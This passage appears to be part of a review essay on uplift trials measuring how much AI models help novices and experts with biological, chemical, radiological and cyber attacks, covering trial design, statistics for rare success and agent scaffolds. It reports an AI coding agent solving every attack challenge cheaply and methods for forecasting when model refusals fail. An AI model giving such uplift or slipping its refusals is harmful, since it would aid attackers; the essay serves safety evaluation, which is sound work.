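A person with an AI can do worse than the AI alone, because a novice who checks an answer without understanding the subject may well reject a correct one. More than four in five participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. A trial in which novices chat with a model can therefore understate what they would achieve by handing it the whole task. This applies only to work that the model can do alone, which does not yet include most laboratory bench work.

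Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, was much larger and asked for complete plans instead of answers to questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports on 527 participants who wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. For the first three kinds, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. Each participant played an invented attacker with a short biography and a budget, which was $7,500 in every scenario except the nuclear one.

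One group planned for six hours with a then-unreleased Amazon model, and two groups planned with ordinary internet search. One of the internet groups then returned for four hours to revise its plans with the model. This design separated the model's help in writing a plan from its help in improving an existing one. Panels of specialists rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI.

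Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the rating scale in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. In at least one of the four fields, the model significantly improved one kind of plan, new or revised, and significantly worsened the other. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, repeated the test and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

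The specialists judged that between 19% and 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the field, contained expert-quality instruction. This instruction did not reliably produce better plans than internet search did. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are predictions. The raters sometimes disagreed. For the AI-assisted biological plans, technical specialists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 25%.

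The most recent trial is one of the least informative. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Twenty people with no scientific education spent five hours writing a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person contributed about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

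Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial cannot support this because it had no group without AI. At best, it could show whether Beam helps more than a model people can already download, which is what the company needed to know for its release decision. Even then, with only 20 participants, 17 of whom scored zero, there is little to compare. Beam scored 52% on the text questions of the practical virology test, against 21% for human experts, according to the same report. As in the Scale AI trial, a high score for the model did not mean that novices could use it equally well.

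Experts have taken part in some written trials since OpenAI's. In April 2026, Anthropic reported one in which PhD-level biologists wrote a virology protocol. Those with the company's Mythos Preview model earned about 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. This gain was considerably larger than the one OpenAI found with GPT-4, although the tasks and scoring were different. The biologists using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors each, and nobody produced a complete protocol.

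### Cyberattacks by novices and technical people

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people less skilled than expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers sorted 157 people by skill and gave half of them AI tools, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that make up a complete operation. The chains covered moving through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and using software flaws.

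In the trial reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), participants had eight hours, and some of the technical group had a background in cybersecurity. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most of the estimates for completing a whole chain were statistically insignificant, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues say the evidence that novices gained more is limited.

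Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people enough basic skill, or enough motivation, to continue. If they are right, the effect outside a trial could be larger than the completion rates imply, because more novices might start an attack and fewer might give up early.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These figures were also not statistically significant. They cover only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker participants finish, those who finished with AI and those who finished without it were not equally skilled to begin with.

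The trial did not include expert attackers or teams, and it tested AI as a chatbot. When the RAND researchers later gave the same challenges to an AI agent, it solved each one in under an hour.

A 72-hour hacking contest on the training platform Hack The Box provides some rare data on teams. In it, 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight each attempted at least one of 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human teams solved at least one.

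Reports differ on who benefited most. In Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the advantage in solving challenges is largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The contest cannot show who benefits most because agents were not randomly assigned to teams. Teams that entered with agents may have been more skilled or more committed from the start, and a team's final rank partly reflects the help it got from agents.

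### Why the results differ

The age of the models explains little of the difference between the three best-known trials, because Active Site, Scale AI and RAND all offered participants o3, Gemini 2.5 and recent versions of Claude. The trials differed much more in their tasks, participants and measures of success.

Physical work is the most obvious difference. People can answer a virology question by copying the right option from a screen, but to grow cells they have to keep them free of contamination and recognise when they look unhealthy. Those skills are easier to learn from video than from text, which would explain why Active Site's participants valued YouTube so highly.

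But physical skill cannot be the whole explanation. Growing cells takes considerable physical skill, yet Active Site's participants gained more from AI on that task than on any other. They gained nothing on DNA assembly, where much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right sequences and materials before the laboratory work began. In the Scale AI trial, the largest gain came on a DNA design task done on a computer, where scores averaged 78% with AI and 17% without it. The two DNA tasks were not identical, and the computer-based one ended before any laboratory work. But the participants also differed, because those who did the computer-based task could program, which Active Site did not require.

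The two results differ less than the headline figures suggest, because the studies measured success differently. Active Site's main outcome required success at three difficult tasks in sequence, whereas Scale AI averaged scores over many separate questions. Scale AI's figure of 4.16 is also a ratio of odds, while Active Site's figure of 1.25 for growing cells is a ratio of probabilities. Expressed as a ratio of odds, the Active Site figure is about 1.8, so Scale AI's effect is still much larger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. It recommends separately measuring the search for information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

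More time can increase uplift or reduce it. In the Scale AI trial, people with AI improved on most tests as they worked, while the control group's scores hardly changed. Over eight weeks in a laboratory, however, people without AI also have time to watch videos and learn from their mistakes. Active Site's clearest finding was that AI users grew cells successfully sooner. The time saved could matter much more to an attacker with a deadline than to one who has a year.

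The evidence is inconsistent on whether AI helps experts or novices more. Experts appeared to gain more than students from GPT-4, while novices appeared to gain more than technical people in RAND's easiest attack chain. One plausible reason is that help matters most when a task is slightly beyond what a person can do alone. Many technical participants may have been able to complete the easiest chain without AI, and the harder chains may have been too difficult for anyone to complete even with it. Novices may also be unable to use advice that an expert would find valuable. Active Site found no sign that previous biology experience affected how much AI helped participants grow cells, but they all had so little experience that a difference would have been hard to see.

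People also vary in how well they use AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals doing ordinary work, not misuse. Experts more often divided the task into parts, directed the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often copied its answers, left the work to it and checked only superficially. The novices' habits are not always a disadvantage, since the study found that people tended to complete less when they worked in ways that preserved their understanding. Copying works well when the model is right, as it often was on Scale AI's tests, but not when it supplies the wrong DNA sequence.

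In the Active Site trial, neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. Two in five AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph of their cells would have been an obvious thing to ask about. Some of Scale AI's participants, by contrast, already had experience testing language models and writing prompts for them.

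### The groups that trials have missed

The most obvious gap is that there appears to be no published trial comparing trained biologists' laboratory work with and without AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested experts, but on written tasks. Trained biologists could use the models' advice without first having to learn how to handle the equipment, so the results for novices are weak evidence of how much AI would help experts.

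Gupta and colleagues defend leaving out people with more training because those people can already plan an attack, and because including them would inflate the measured effect by mixing existing skill with help from AI. The second reason is mistaken if the control group has the same training, because comparing equally skilled groups removes the effect of existing skill. They also argue that company safety policies mostly concern whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a serious threat. This is a fair account of many policies, but leaving out trained people limits what the trial can show about total harm. According to the biosecurity review, states and similarly resourced groups will probably gain less in relative terms, but even a modest gain could matter more in their hands.

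Organised teams have been studied almost as little. In the main trials, participants worked alone, and Active Site took steps to stop them asking anyone for help. Apart from the hacking contest, the main exception is an early RAND study of biological attack planning, which gave language models to some of 15 small teams. Gupta and colleagues report that RAND found no significant difference in viability between plans made with and without the models, but the models dated from the summer of 2023. A team can assign its best AI user to the model and its best technician to the laboratory, so its uplift cannot be worked out from the results of people tested separately.

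No published trial has given a well-resourced group months to work on a problem with and without AI, so judgements about well-resourced attackers have to rely on other evidence. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that it thought its Mythos 5 model could significantly help such attackers if it had no safeguards.

These trials also did not test insiders, whose advantage is legitimate access, since none gave some participants more access than others. The biosecurity review treats insiders as a separate risk because they can get around identity checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model itself less effective.

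No participants closely match even the two attackers Zhang described as examples for the taxonomy, the lone microbiologist and the criminal group of five.

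## Recruiting stand-ins for attackers and measuring rare success

Trials rely on stand-ins because people who plan serious attacks hide their plans, and a researcher who found one would have to call the police rather than enrol them. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of running uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse. Most studies recruited whoever was easiest to reach, through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches, and the median study had 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials.

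### How volunteers differ from attackers

Volunteers take part for reasons unrelated to causing harm. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Amazon tried to supply a motive by having its participants play invented attackers. Gupta and colleagues changed the character for the nuclear scenario because they thought the first one's ideology did not fit the pursuit of nuclear weapons. Such a profile can help participants choose as the attacker would, but it cannot make them care whether the plan works.

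Paying participants is a crude substitute for an attacker's motive. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that pay could imitate an attacker's drive, but warn that it may attract people who are mainly interested in the money. Ethical rules also forbid payments large enough to pressure people. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect most trials to use college students, who are often well motivated and already know something about AI.

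Volunteers can quit, and 25 of Active Site's 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Those who stayed had up to 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study the subject at home. An attacker working full time would pass 156 hours in about four weeks and could continue for months.

In other respects, volunteers face an easier task than attackers. They work openly with harmless materials in a laboratory that someone else has equipped, and they know the task is possible because the researchers assigned it. An attacker has to hide purchases, risks arrest or infection, and may give up out of fear. A trial can therefore overstate what attackers would achieve as well as understate it.

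These differences may not cancel out between the two groups in a trial, because motive could change the uplift itself. The gap between the groups would shrink if determined people without AI spent weeks finding what a chatbot would have supplied in a minute. It would widen if determined people with AI kept correcting its mistakes long after a paid student had lost patience. None of the trials described so far can show which effect is larger.

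Professionals are closer to skilled attackers in ability, but they are scarce and expensive. One of Paskov's interviewees studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. METR expects teams of scientific experts to be much harder to recruit than novices, and notes that success is also harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. It still wants researchers to start piloting trials with such teams now. Suitable novices also take effort to find. Amazon invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and 527 ended up in the study.

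Paskov and colleagues describe several partial remedies for the recruitment problem. Companies often release a product to some customers before others, and researchers could compare the two groups while only one has it. This comparison would include any real attackers among the customers, but researchers would have to observe their attacks, which is more feasible for phishing than for biological weapons. Researchers can also give more weight to participants who resemble the group of interest. That works only if the trial includes such people, so weighting the results of a trial on undergraduates can't show how experienced virologists would perform. The interviewees also mentioned simulated participants, mainly for pilot studies.

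### Skill with AI

One interviewee expected a person who had never used generative AI to show little uplift at first, and perhaps much more after six months of practice. This is a problem if participants are less skilled with AI than the attackers they represent, or if one group is by chance more skilled than the other.

The proposed remedies are to measure skill during recruitment, assign people to groups at random within each skill level, train everyone, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Amazon tried to balance its groups by earlier experience with language models. METR suspects that many participants in Active Site's trial were slow to learn how to use the models well, even after four hours of training. A trial's result depends on both what the model can do and how well people can use it, so a disappointing result could come from either.

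How much training to give participants depends on the question. Four hours may be enough to find out what ordinary novices can do today. But release decisions usually depend on what people will be able to do over the next few years, as they get better at using AI, and finding that out requires long training or participants who already use AI heavily. An interviewee complained that researchers often confuse the two questions.

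### The comparison group

The control group's tools determine what the trial measures. Paskov's interviewees had seen control groups with basic internet search, with other software and with access to human experts. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so ordinary search is no longer free of AI. Active Site blocked these summaries, and in the Scale AI trial Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use a search tab without them. Both trials therefore compared AI with search that lacked the summaries most people now see.

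That comparison makes sense for a government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. A developer deciding whether to release one more model has reason to compare it with the models people can already get, as Reflection AI did. But repeating such comparisons can hide a large change, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If five models in a row each raise the chance of success by a fifth over the one before, together they multiply it by about two and a half, though none of the five trials looks alarming.

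Paskov and colleagues report support for standard sets of tools for control groups in each field, with researchers stating which earlier technology they are comparing AI with and why. A trial could also include both kinds of control group, but it would need more participants.

### Secret AI use and the effect of expectations

Control participants in an AI trial can open a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients given a placebo in a drug trial usually cannot buy the experimental drug. Participants in the AI group may also pass tips to the control group, for instance if they share a classroom.

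The interviewees suggested blocking AI on the network, lending participants restricted laptops, separating the groups and monitoring what people use. They also proposed a final amnesty in which participants could admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Active Site did much of this, issuing laptops and phones, blocking AI services on both the devices and the network, and keeping the groups in separate rooms. In the exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional AI use. Hong and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they excluded those four.

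Cheating on this scale does little damage. If a share c of the control group gets as much help from AI as the AI group does, then:

measured difference = (1 − c) × true difference

The trial would measure 95% of the true difference if c, the share of people who cheated, were 5%, but only 60% of it if c were 40%. Estimating c depends on people answering honestly about whether they cheated.

Removing participants who break the rules may introduce a new error, because they may be the most determined or the most desperate, and there is no matching set of people to remove from the AI group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows the practice of medical researchers. The main analysis keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, and a secondary analysis estimates the effect among people who followed the rules.

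Paying participants for good results would imitate an attacker's motivation better, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that control participants used AI outside the study's platform, but argued that most of those doing the written tasks had little reason to, because they were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers.

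Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, and no placebo exists for one. Those with AI may try harder because they expect to succeed, while those without it may feel disadvantaged. Researchers can still hide the group assignments from the people who mark the results, as Active Site did by mixing the samples first. The 2026 guidelines also suggest giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features switched off, so that the effects of a better interface are not mistaken for the effects of AI.

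Researchers may not always want to remove the effect of expectations, since real attackers have expectations too. If access to AI makes someone confident enough to keep going, that confidence is part of the uplift that matters for public safety. But the effect gets in the way when the aim is to compare two models. Short trials may be more vulnerable to it because participants have less time to become disappointed with the models, as Active Site's AI users did.

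### What no successes can rule out

Even a trial with ideal stand-ins has to measure something that almost never happens. Suppose each person in some population has the same chance p of succeeding at a task. The chance that n of them all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

When all n trials fail, statisticians usually set the upper limit on the success rate p at the value that would give this result a 5% chance. For n above about 30, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, it is about 4.6/n.

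| People tested, all of whom fail | Highest success rate still plausible | Successes at that rate if 1,000 people try |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260 |
| 77 | 3.8% | 38 |
| 150 | 2% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 |

The row for 77 people matches the size of Active Site's AI group. If all of them had failed, the result would still have been compatible with a success rate of nearly 4%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people, which is unrealistic for a laboratory.

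The true rate could be zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to collecting evidence on the harms of medical treatments, warns readers not to treat "no events" as proof that a treatment is harmless. It advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Readers of a misuse trial should ask the same questions, and also who took part. The 3/n limit applies only to people like those tested, so 30,000 failures by undergraduates would reveal very little about trained virologists.

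### Detecting a change in a small number

Some of Active Site's control group succeeded, so its researchers had to compare two low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, so this power calculation no longer applied.

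Detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power, at the 5% significance level, requires about 320 people per group, far more than Active Site's trial had. In that trial, a doubling would have added about five successes, and luck could easily have moved the gap between the groups by three or four. Hong and colleagues estimate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling.

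The control group's success rate is hard to predict. Active Site consulted experts and ran pilot tests, but DNA assembly and virus production still turned out to be much harder than expected, and growing cells much easier. Hong and colleagues conclude that future trials may need larger pilots or more time.

A trial with 640 people would be more than four times the size of Active Site's, which already needed morning and afternoon shifts. METR puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million. For comparison, it puts the cost of two well-known sets of biology questions at about $0.4 million for a virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. METR thinks the main obstacle is finding capable staff, especially people who can organise such a project. Four people worked on the original trial for more than a year.

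METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, paid for jointly by AI companies or run by government institutes, and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model to a trial costs little more, but getting separate results for each model would require more participants. The plan also depends on companies being able to tighten their safeguards if a trial produces worrying results after a model's release, which they cannot do for open-weight models.

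METR also recommends collecting forecasts before the results are known, as Active Site did. Several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat when the results fell short of the predictions. Without the forecasts, people could easily have claimed later that everyone had expected the result.

### How an average can hide a dangerous minority

The 3/n rule assumes everyone is equally likely to succeed, and an uplift figure is normally an average over the group. Neither suits misuse, where one success in a thousand may account for all the harm. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from zero to 50% for one person in a hundred and does nothing for the rest. The average rises by half a percentage point, which no trial of ordinary size would detect. A group of 75 people would include no one from this minority about 47% of the time.

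The average can stay the same or fall while the danger grows. AI might help a few very able participants do something far more harmful than they could before, but also distract some mediocre ones who would otherwise have barely succeeded. Their failures would then cancel out the able participants' new successes in the average.

Amazon's results depended on how the scores were summarized. The main test used average scores, and only the radiological plans passed. Gupta and colleagues also tested whether at least 10% of AI-assisted plans contained expert-level instruction, and all four fields passed. This second test had no control group, so it does not measure uplift, but it would detect a minority of strong plans that an average hides. The specialists' average estimate of a 7% chance of delivering a biological weapon could also hide such a minority. It could mean a 7% chance for every plan,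 or a 70% chance for one plan in ten and none for the others.

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends naming the important subgroups in advance and testing whether the effect differs between them, but warns that this takes about four times as many people as measuring the overall effect. By that rule of thumb, Active Site would have needed nearly 1,300 people per group to test whether AI helped one kind of novice more than another. Researchers also have to be able to identify the subgroups beforehand. They can compare people with and without biology courses, but a talent for getting good answers from a chatbot may show only after the work has started.

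### Getting more out of a small sample

Researchers can score the steps towards the goal as well as the goal itself. Many more people complete early steps than finish, so there is more to compare. Hong and colleagues did this and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. But more progress does not always mean more finished work. The AI group was behind on only one of the 22 steps, the last step of DNA assembly, which produced the finished DNA. The 22 steps are also not independent evidence, since anyone who reached a late step had usually passed the earlier ones.

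Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even those who failed the previous one. This prevents a hard early step from obscuring AI's effect on later ones. Researchers can also check directly whether the same few able people succeed every time, a possibility raised by Active Site's completion rates. The weakness is that giving participants fresh materials at every stage removes the small errors that build up over a real project.

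Recruiting unusually able people makes success less rare. If able participants succeed 30% of the time without AI, a trial needs only about 42 of them per group to detect a doubling to 60%, compared with 320 per group to detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. This is probably the cheapest way to look for a dangerous minority. Recruiters can partly identify able people in advance. In Active Site's control group, people who had done better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to grow cells successfully. But able people may gain less from AI because they need it less, or more because they use it better, so their uplift can't be assumed to match everyone's. Estimating total harm from the result also requires knowing how common such people are among those who would attempt an attack.

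Pooling results across tasks gives a steadier estimate when each task has few successes. Active Site's pooled model assumed that AI's effects on different tasks were related, and used each task's results to refine the estimates for the others. For the three core tasks together, it estimated that AI made completion 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35, although the raw completion rate was slightly lower with AI. The assumption is reasonable if the tasks resemble each other, but if AI helps enormously with one task and hardly at all with the rest, pooling misleads by pulling the estimate for that task towards the average. Pooling also doesn't make up for having few participants. Ten people who answer hundreds of questions, as in one part of the Scale AI trial, can provide a good estimate of their own uplift but little information about how much people vary.

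A more ambitious method extrapolates from the most extreme cases in a sample to rarer ones outside it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for requests to a model rather than for people. Even a request that the model refuses nearly every time has a small probability of producing a harmful answer. They measured that probability for each request in a sample, then estimated the highest probability among many more requests.

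The method relies on a pattern in the highest probabilities. Write Q(n) for the probability that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, the researchers expect a straight line:

−log(−log Q(n)) = A + B × log n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 100 has at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and one request in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Along the line, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would therefore have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance. A tester who had tried only 1,000 requests and seen no harmful answer would still have good reason to worry.

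Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in samples of 100 to 1,000 requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used it to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method based on the whole sample was too low 72% of the time. Most of the tests used the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but only roughly related to how useful an answer would be.

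The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same source as the sample and that users do not adapt when the model refuses, though attackers do. The researchers also checked the method only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to measure the small probabilities, but forecasting from them still requires knowing what users will ask.

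Applying the method to people would be much harder. A tester can send a model the same request hundreds of times, and each answer is independent of the others. A person learns from their first attempt at a laboratory task, so repeated attempts can't measure their chance of success in the same way. The extrapolated line would also depend on ten people out of perhaps 75. And the rare attacker who matters may have a doctorate or a team, and so belong to a different population from the one the trial sampled. For now, extrapolation can help estimate how often a model's refusals will fail, but not how many people could act on the answer.

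### Describing behaviour or testing a hypothesis

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their ten-person trial at Los Alamos that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants do, which mistakes they make at each stage and how they react when the AI is wrong. These records can reveal problems that a comparison of success rates would miss. In their trial, for example, the AI confused volunteers by describing red buttons that did not exist, which suggested to the researchers that refusing to give instructions for laboratory equipment might be a useful safeguard.

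They still think larger trials are better, and offer a rule of thumb for the size of the AI group. The number of people should be about one divided by the chance that the imagined attacker gives up after a failure, so 100 people if that chance is 1%. They want the trial to be large enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But an attacker's chance of giving up has no obvious connection with how often AI leads to success. Even if the two were equal, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and it would take about 300 people to reach 95%.

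*Principles and Guidelines* takes nearly the opposite approach. It asks researchers to register their hypotheses in advance, calculate the sample size they need and require stronger evidence for new claims, with a significance level of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. It asks for this because a young field with many ways to analyse the same data will otherwise produce false findings that shape later work. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

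The two sides agree on several points. The guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews, and for estimates with ranges instead of just a statement of whether the result is significant. Medical statisticians have accepted some of the Los Alamos argument for small early studies. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* notes that such studies may need statistics that differ from those of designs built around a hypothesis. With five people in each group, a study can sensibly aim only to describe what happened.

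However, a detailed account of ten people's mistakes is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model, because it will not show whether AI doubles the number of successful attacks. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that regulators and designers do not currently need a single go or no-go answer from these studies. That may be true of regulators, but a company with a model ready for sale has to decide whether to release it.

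The stricter significance level reduces false alarms but makes it easier to miss a real danger, which can be the worse error in misuse testing. Detecting the doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 545 people per group instead of 320. In a trial of Active Site's size, the chance of detecting it would fall from about 28% to about 7%, using a two-sided test. A company that treated "not significant" as "safe" would therefore pass more easily under the stricter level, especially with a small trial.

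A safety trial can avoid this by reversing the burden of proof. The organisers state beforehand how much uplift would be unacceptable, and the model passes only if the data rule out uplift that large. The guidelines mention equivalence testing, a method of this kind, for cases where researchers expect little or no effect. Models would then tend to fail small trials, and rightly, because small trials can rarely rule out a large effect. Active Site's main comparison could not rule out that AI made people 2.6 times as likely to complete the core tasks, so the AI would have failed if the limit had been a doubling.

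## Giving the test the tools that users will have

Even a trial large enough to rule out a dangerous amount of uplift does so only for the tools its participants had. Zhang lists the available tools among the assumptions that test designers often overlook. "Tools" here means everything around the model that helps get a job done, including the computing budget (the amount of text the model may read and write on one task). Each tool does work that the user would otherwise have to do.

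| Tool | Work it takes off the user |
|---|---|
| Web search | Finding sources and filling gaps in what the model knows |
| Running code | Typing commands, doing calculations, reading error messages and fixing mistakes |
| Memory | Keeping notes and reminding the model what it has already tried |
| Scaffold | Splitting the job into steps and deciding what to ask for next |
| Teams of agents | Dividing up the work, following several ideas at once and checking results |
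| Specialist scientific software | Calculations and designs that would otherwise need a trained specialist or many experiments |
| A larger computing budget | Persisting after failures and starting again |

These categories overlap, since a scaffold usually controls the other tools. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed public test results to see how much scaffolds matter, also include ready-made guides to particular kinds of task, which save the user from explaining how an expert would do them. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so its memory needs managing. On a long job, some scaffolds replace the older part of the record with a summary, so the user doesn't have to brief the model again.

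### Tools in the product, planned tools and tools that users add

A developer knows which tools its product includes, so it has little excuse for leaving one out of a test. It also knows which tools it plans to add over the next few months. It could test those before each update, as Shevlane and colleagues asked, but testing them before the first release shows whether the plan itself is a problem. The developer of an open-weight model has to test them before release, because it cannot withdraw the model if a later tool makes it dangerous.

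Developers have to guess which of many available tools users will add themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled tools from 76 countries in biology alone. Almost as many of them came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

A profile of the attacker helps testers guess which tools the attacker will have, because someone who only uses existing products will have fewer than someone who builds workflows around models. In its safety policy, which Zhang quotes, Microsoft accepts the general idea that testers should allow for the resources threat actors would have. But the tool set that fits a given profile changes quickly. A scaffold that only a specialist could build one year may be an ordinary product the next, so novices can get much better tools without learning anything new.

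### RAND's retest with an AI agent

RAND's trial of cyberattacks is an example of how quickly this can happen. Its participants used 2025 models as chatbots, and almost none completed the two harder attack chains in eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent program from Anthropic that can run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. They ran it with two 2026 models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and using the models cost less than $20 for the whole set.

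The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. People supervised the runs lightly, to work around frozen processes. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that had recently been too hard for both novices and fairly advanced technical users. They acknowledged that some people would find the installation daunting, but noted that a chatbot can help with it.

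This is strong evidence about what people could buy in April 2026, but weaker evidence about novices, because none took part. The researchers knew the challenges had solutions and could recognise a frozen process, which a beginner might mistake for slow progress or failure. The challenges also had no defenders trying to detect and stop the intruder, and Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include them.

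One model also used progress that another model had left on a target system, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues warn that an agent could similarly exploit a real system that its owners had only partly repaired after an earlier attack. But the leftover progress also means that at least one run did not start from the same point as the human participants. A stricter comparison would restore every target to its original state before each run.

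### Separating the model, the scaffold and the person

The retest changed three things at once. The models were newer, an agent program replaced the chat window, and the person went from working on the problem to watching the agent work. Any of these might explain most of the improvement, so the retest cannot show how much the tools contributed.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Aguirre and colleagues report that the models refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI, and that 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. If the newer models refused less often in the retest, some of the improvement came from fewer refusals rather than greater ability.

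An experiment could separate the effects of the three changes by testing every combination. With two versions of each change, there are eight combinations, and RAND's two studies cover only two of them.

| Scaffold and person's role | 2025 models | 2026 models |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window, person directs the work | RAND's original trial | No result |
| Chat window, person only copies commands and output | No result | No result |
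| Agent, person directs the work | No result | No result |
| Agent, person only starts and restarts it | No result | RAND's retest |

All eight cells would use the same challenges, time limit and computing budget, with fresh copies of the target systems. Researchers would assign participants at random to the four cells in which a person directs the work. Staff following a script could run the other four. With about 75 participants in each of the first four cells, the experiment would need about 300 people, plus a control group without AI to measure uplift.

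The tools might still not account for a fixed share of the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers and the person's role held constant, that the old model completes 5% of attempts through a chat window and 30% as an agent, while the new model completes 15% and 95%. The agent program adds 25 percentage points with the old model and 80 with the new one. Most of the new model's advantage appears only with the agent program, so there is no single answer to which of the two caused the improvement. The experiment would reveal this, whereas comparing the first and last figures would show only a rise of 90 points.

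The most useful missing test, and one of the cheapest, is to run the 2025 models in Claude Code or in a similar program that accepts models from other developers. It would probably cost RAND close to the $20 it spent on the retest. If the 2025 models also solved everything, that would mean the original trial greatly understated what they could do, whereas failure would mean the retest's success required the newer models.

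Some evidence from other tests suggests that the 2025 models would have done fairly well. SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges* describes a study by the security companies Irregular and Wiz in which agents with standard security-testing tools solved nine of ten exercises based on real incidents. The study used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and RAND's participants had access to the first two. The exercises differed from RAND's, though, and may have been easier.

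Newer models matter too. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. These two models are 18 months apart, so the gap between them is probably larger than the gap between the models in RAND's two studies.

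### Changing only the scaffold

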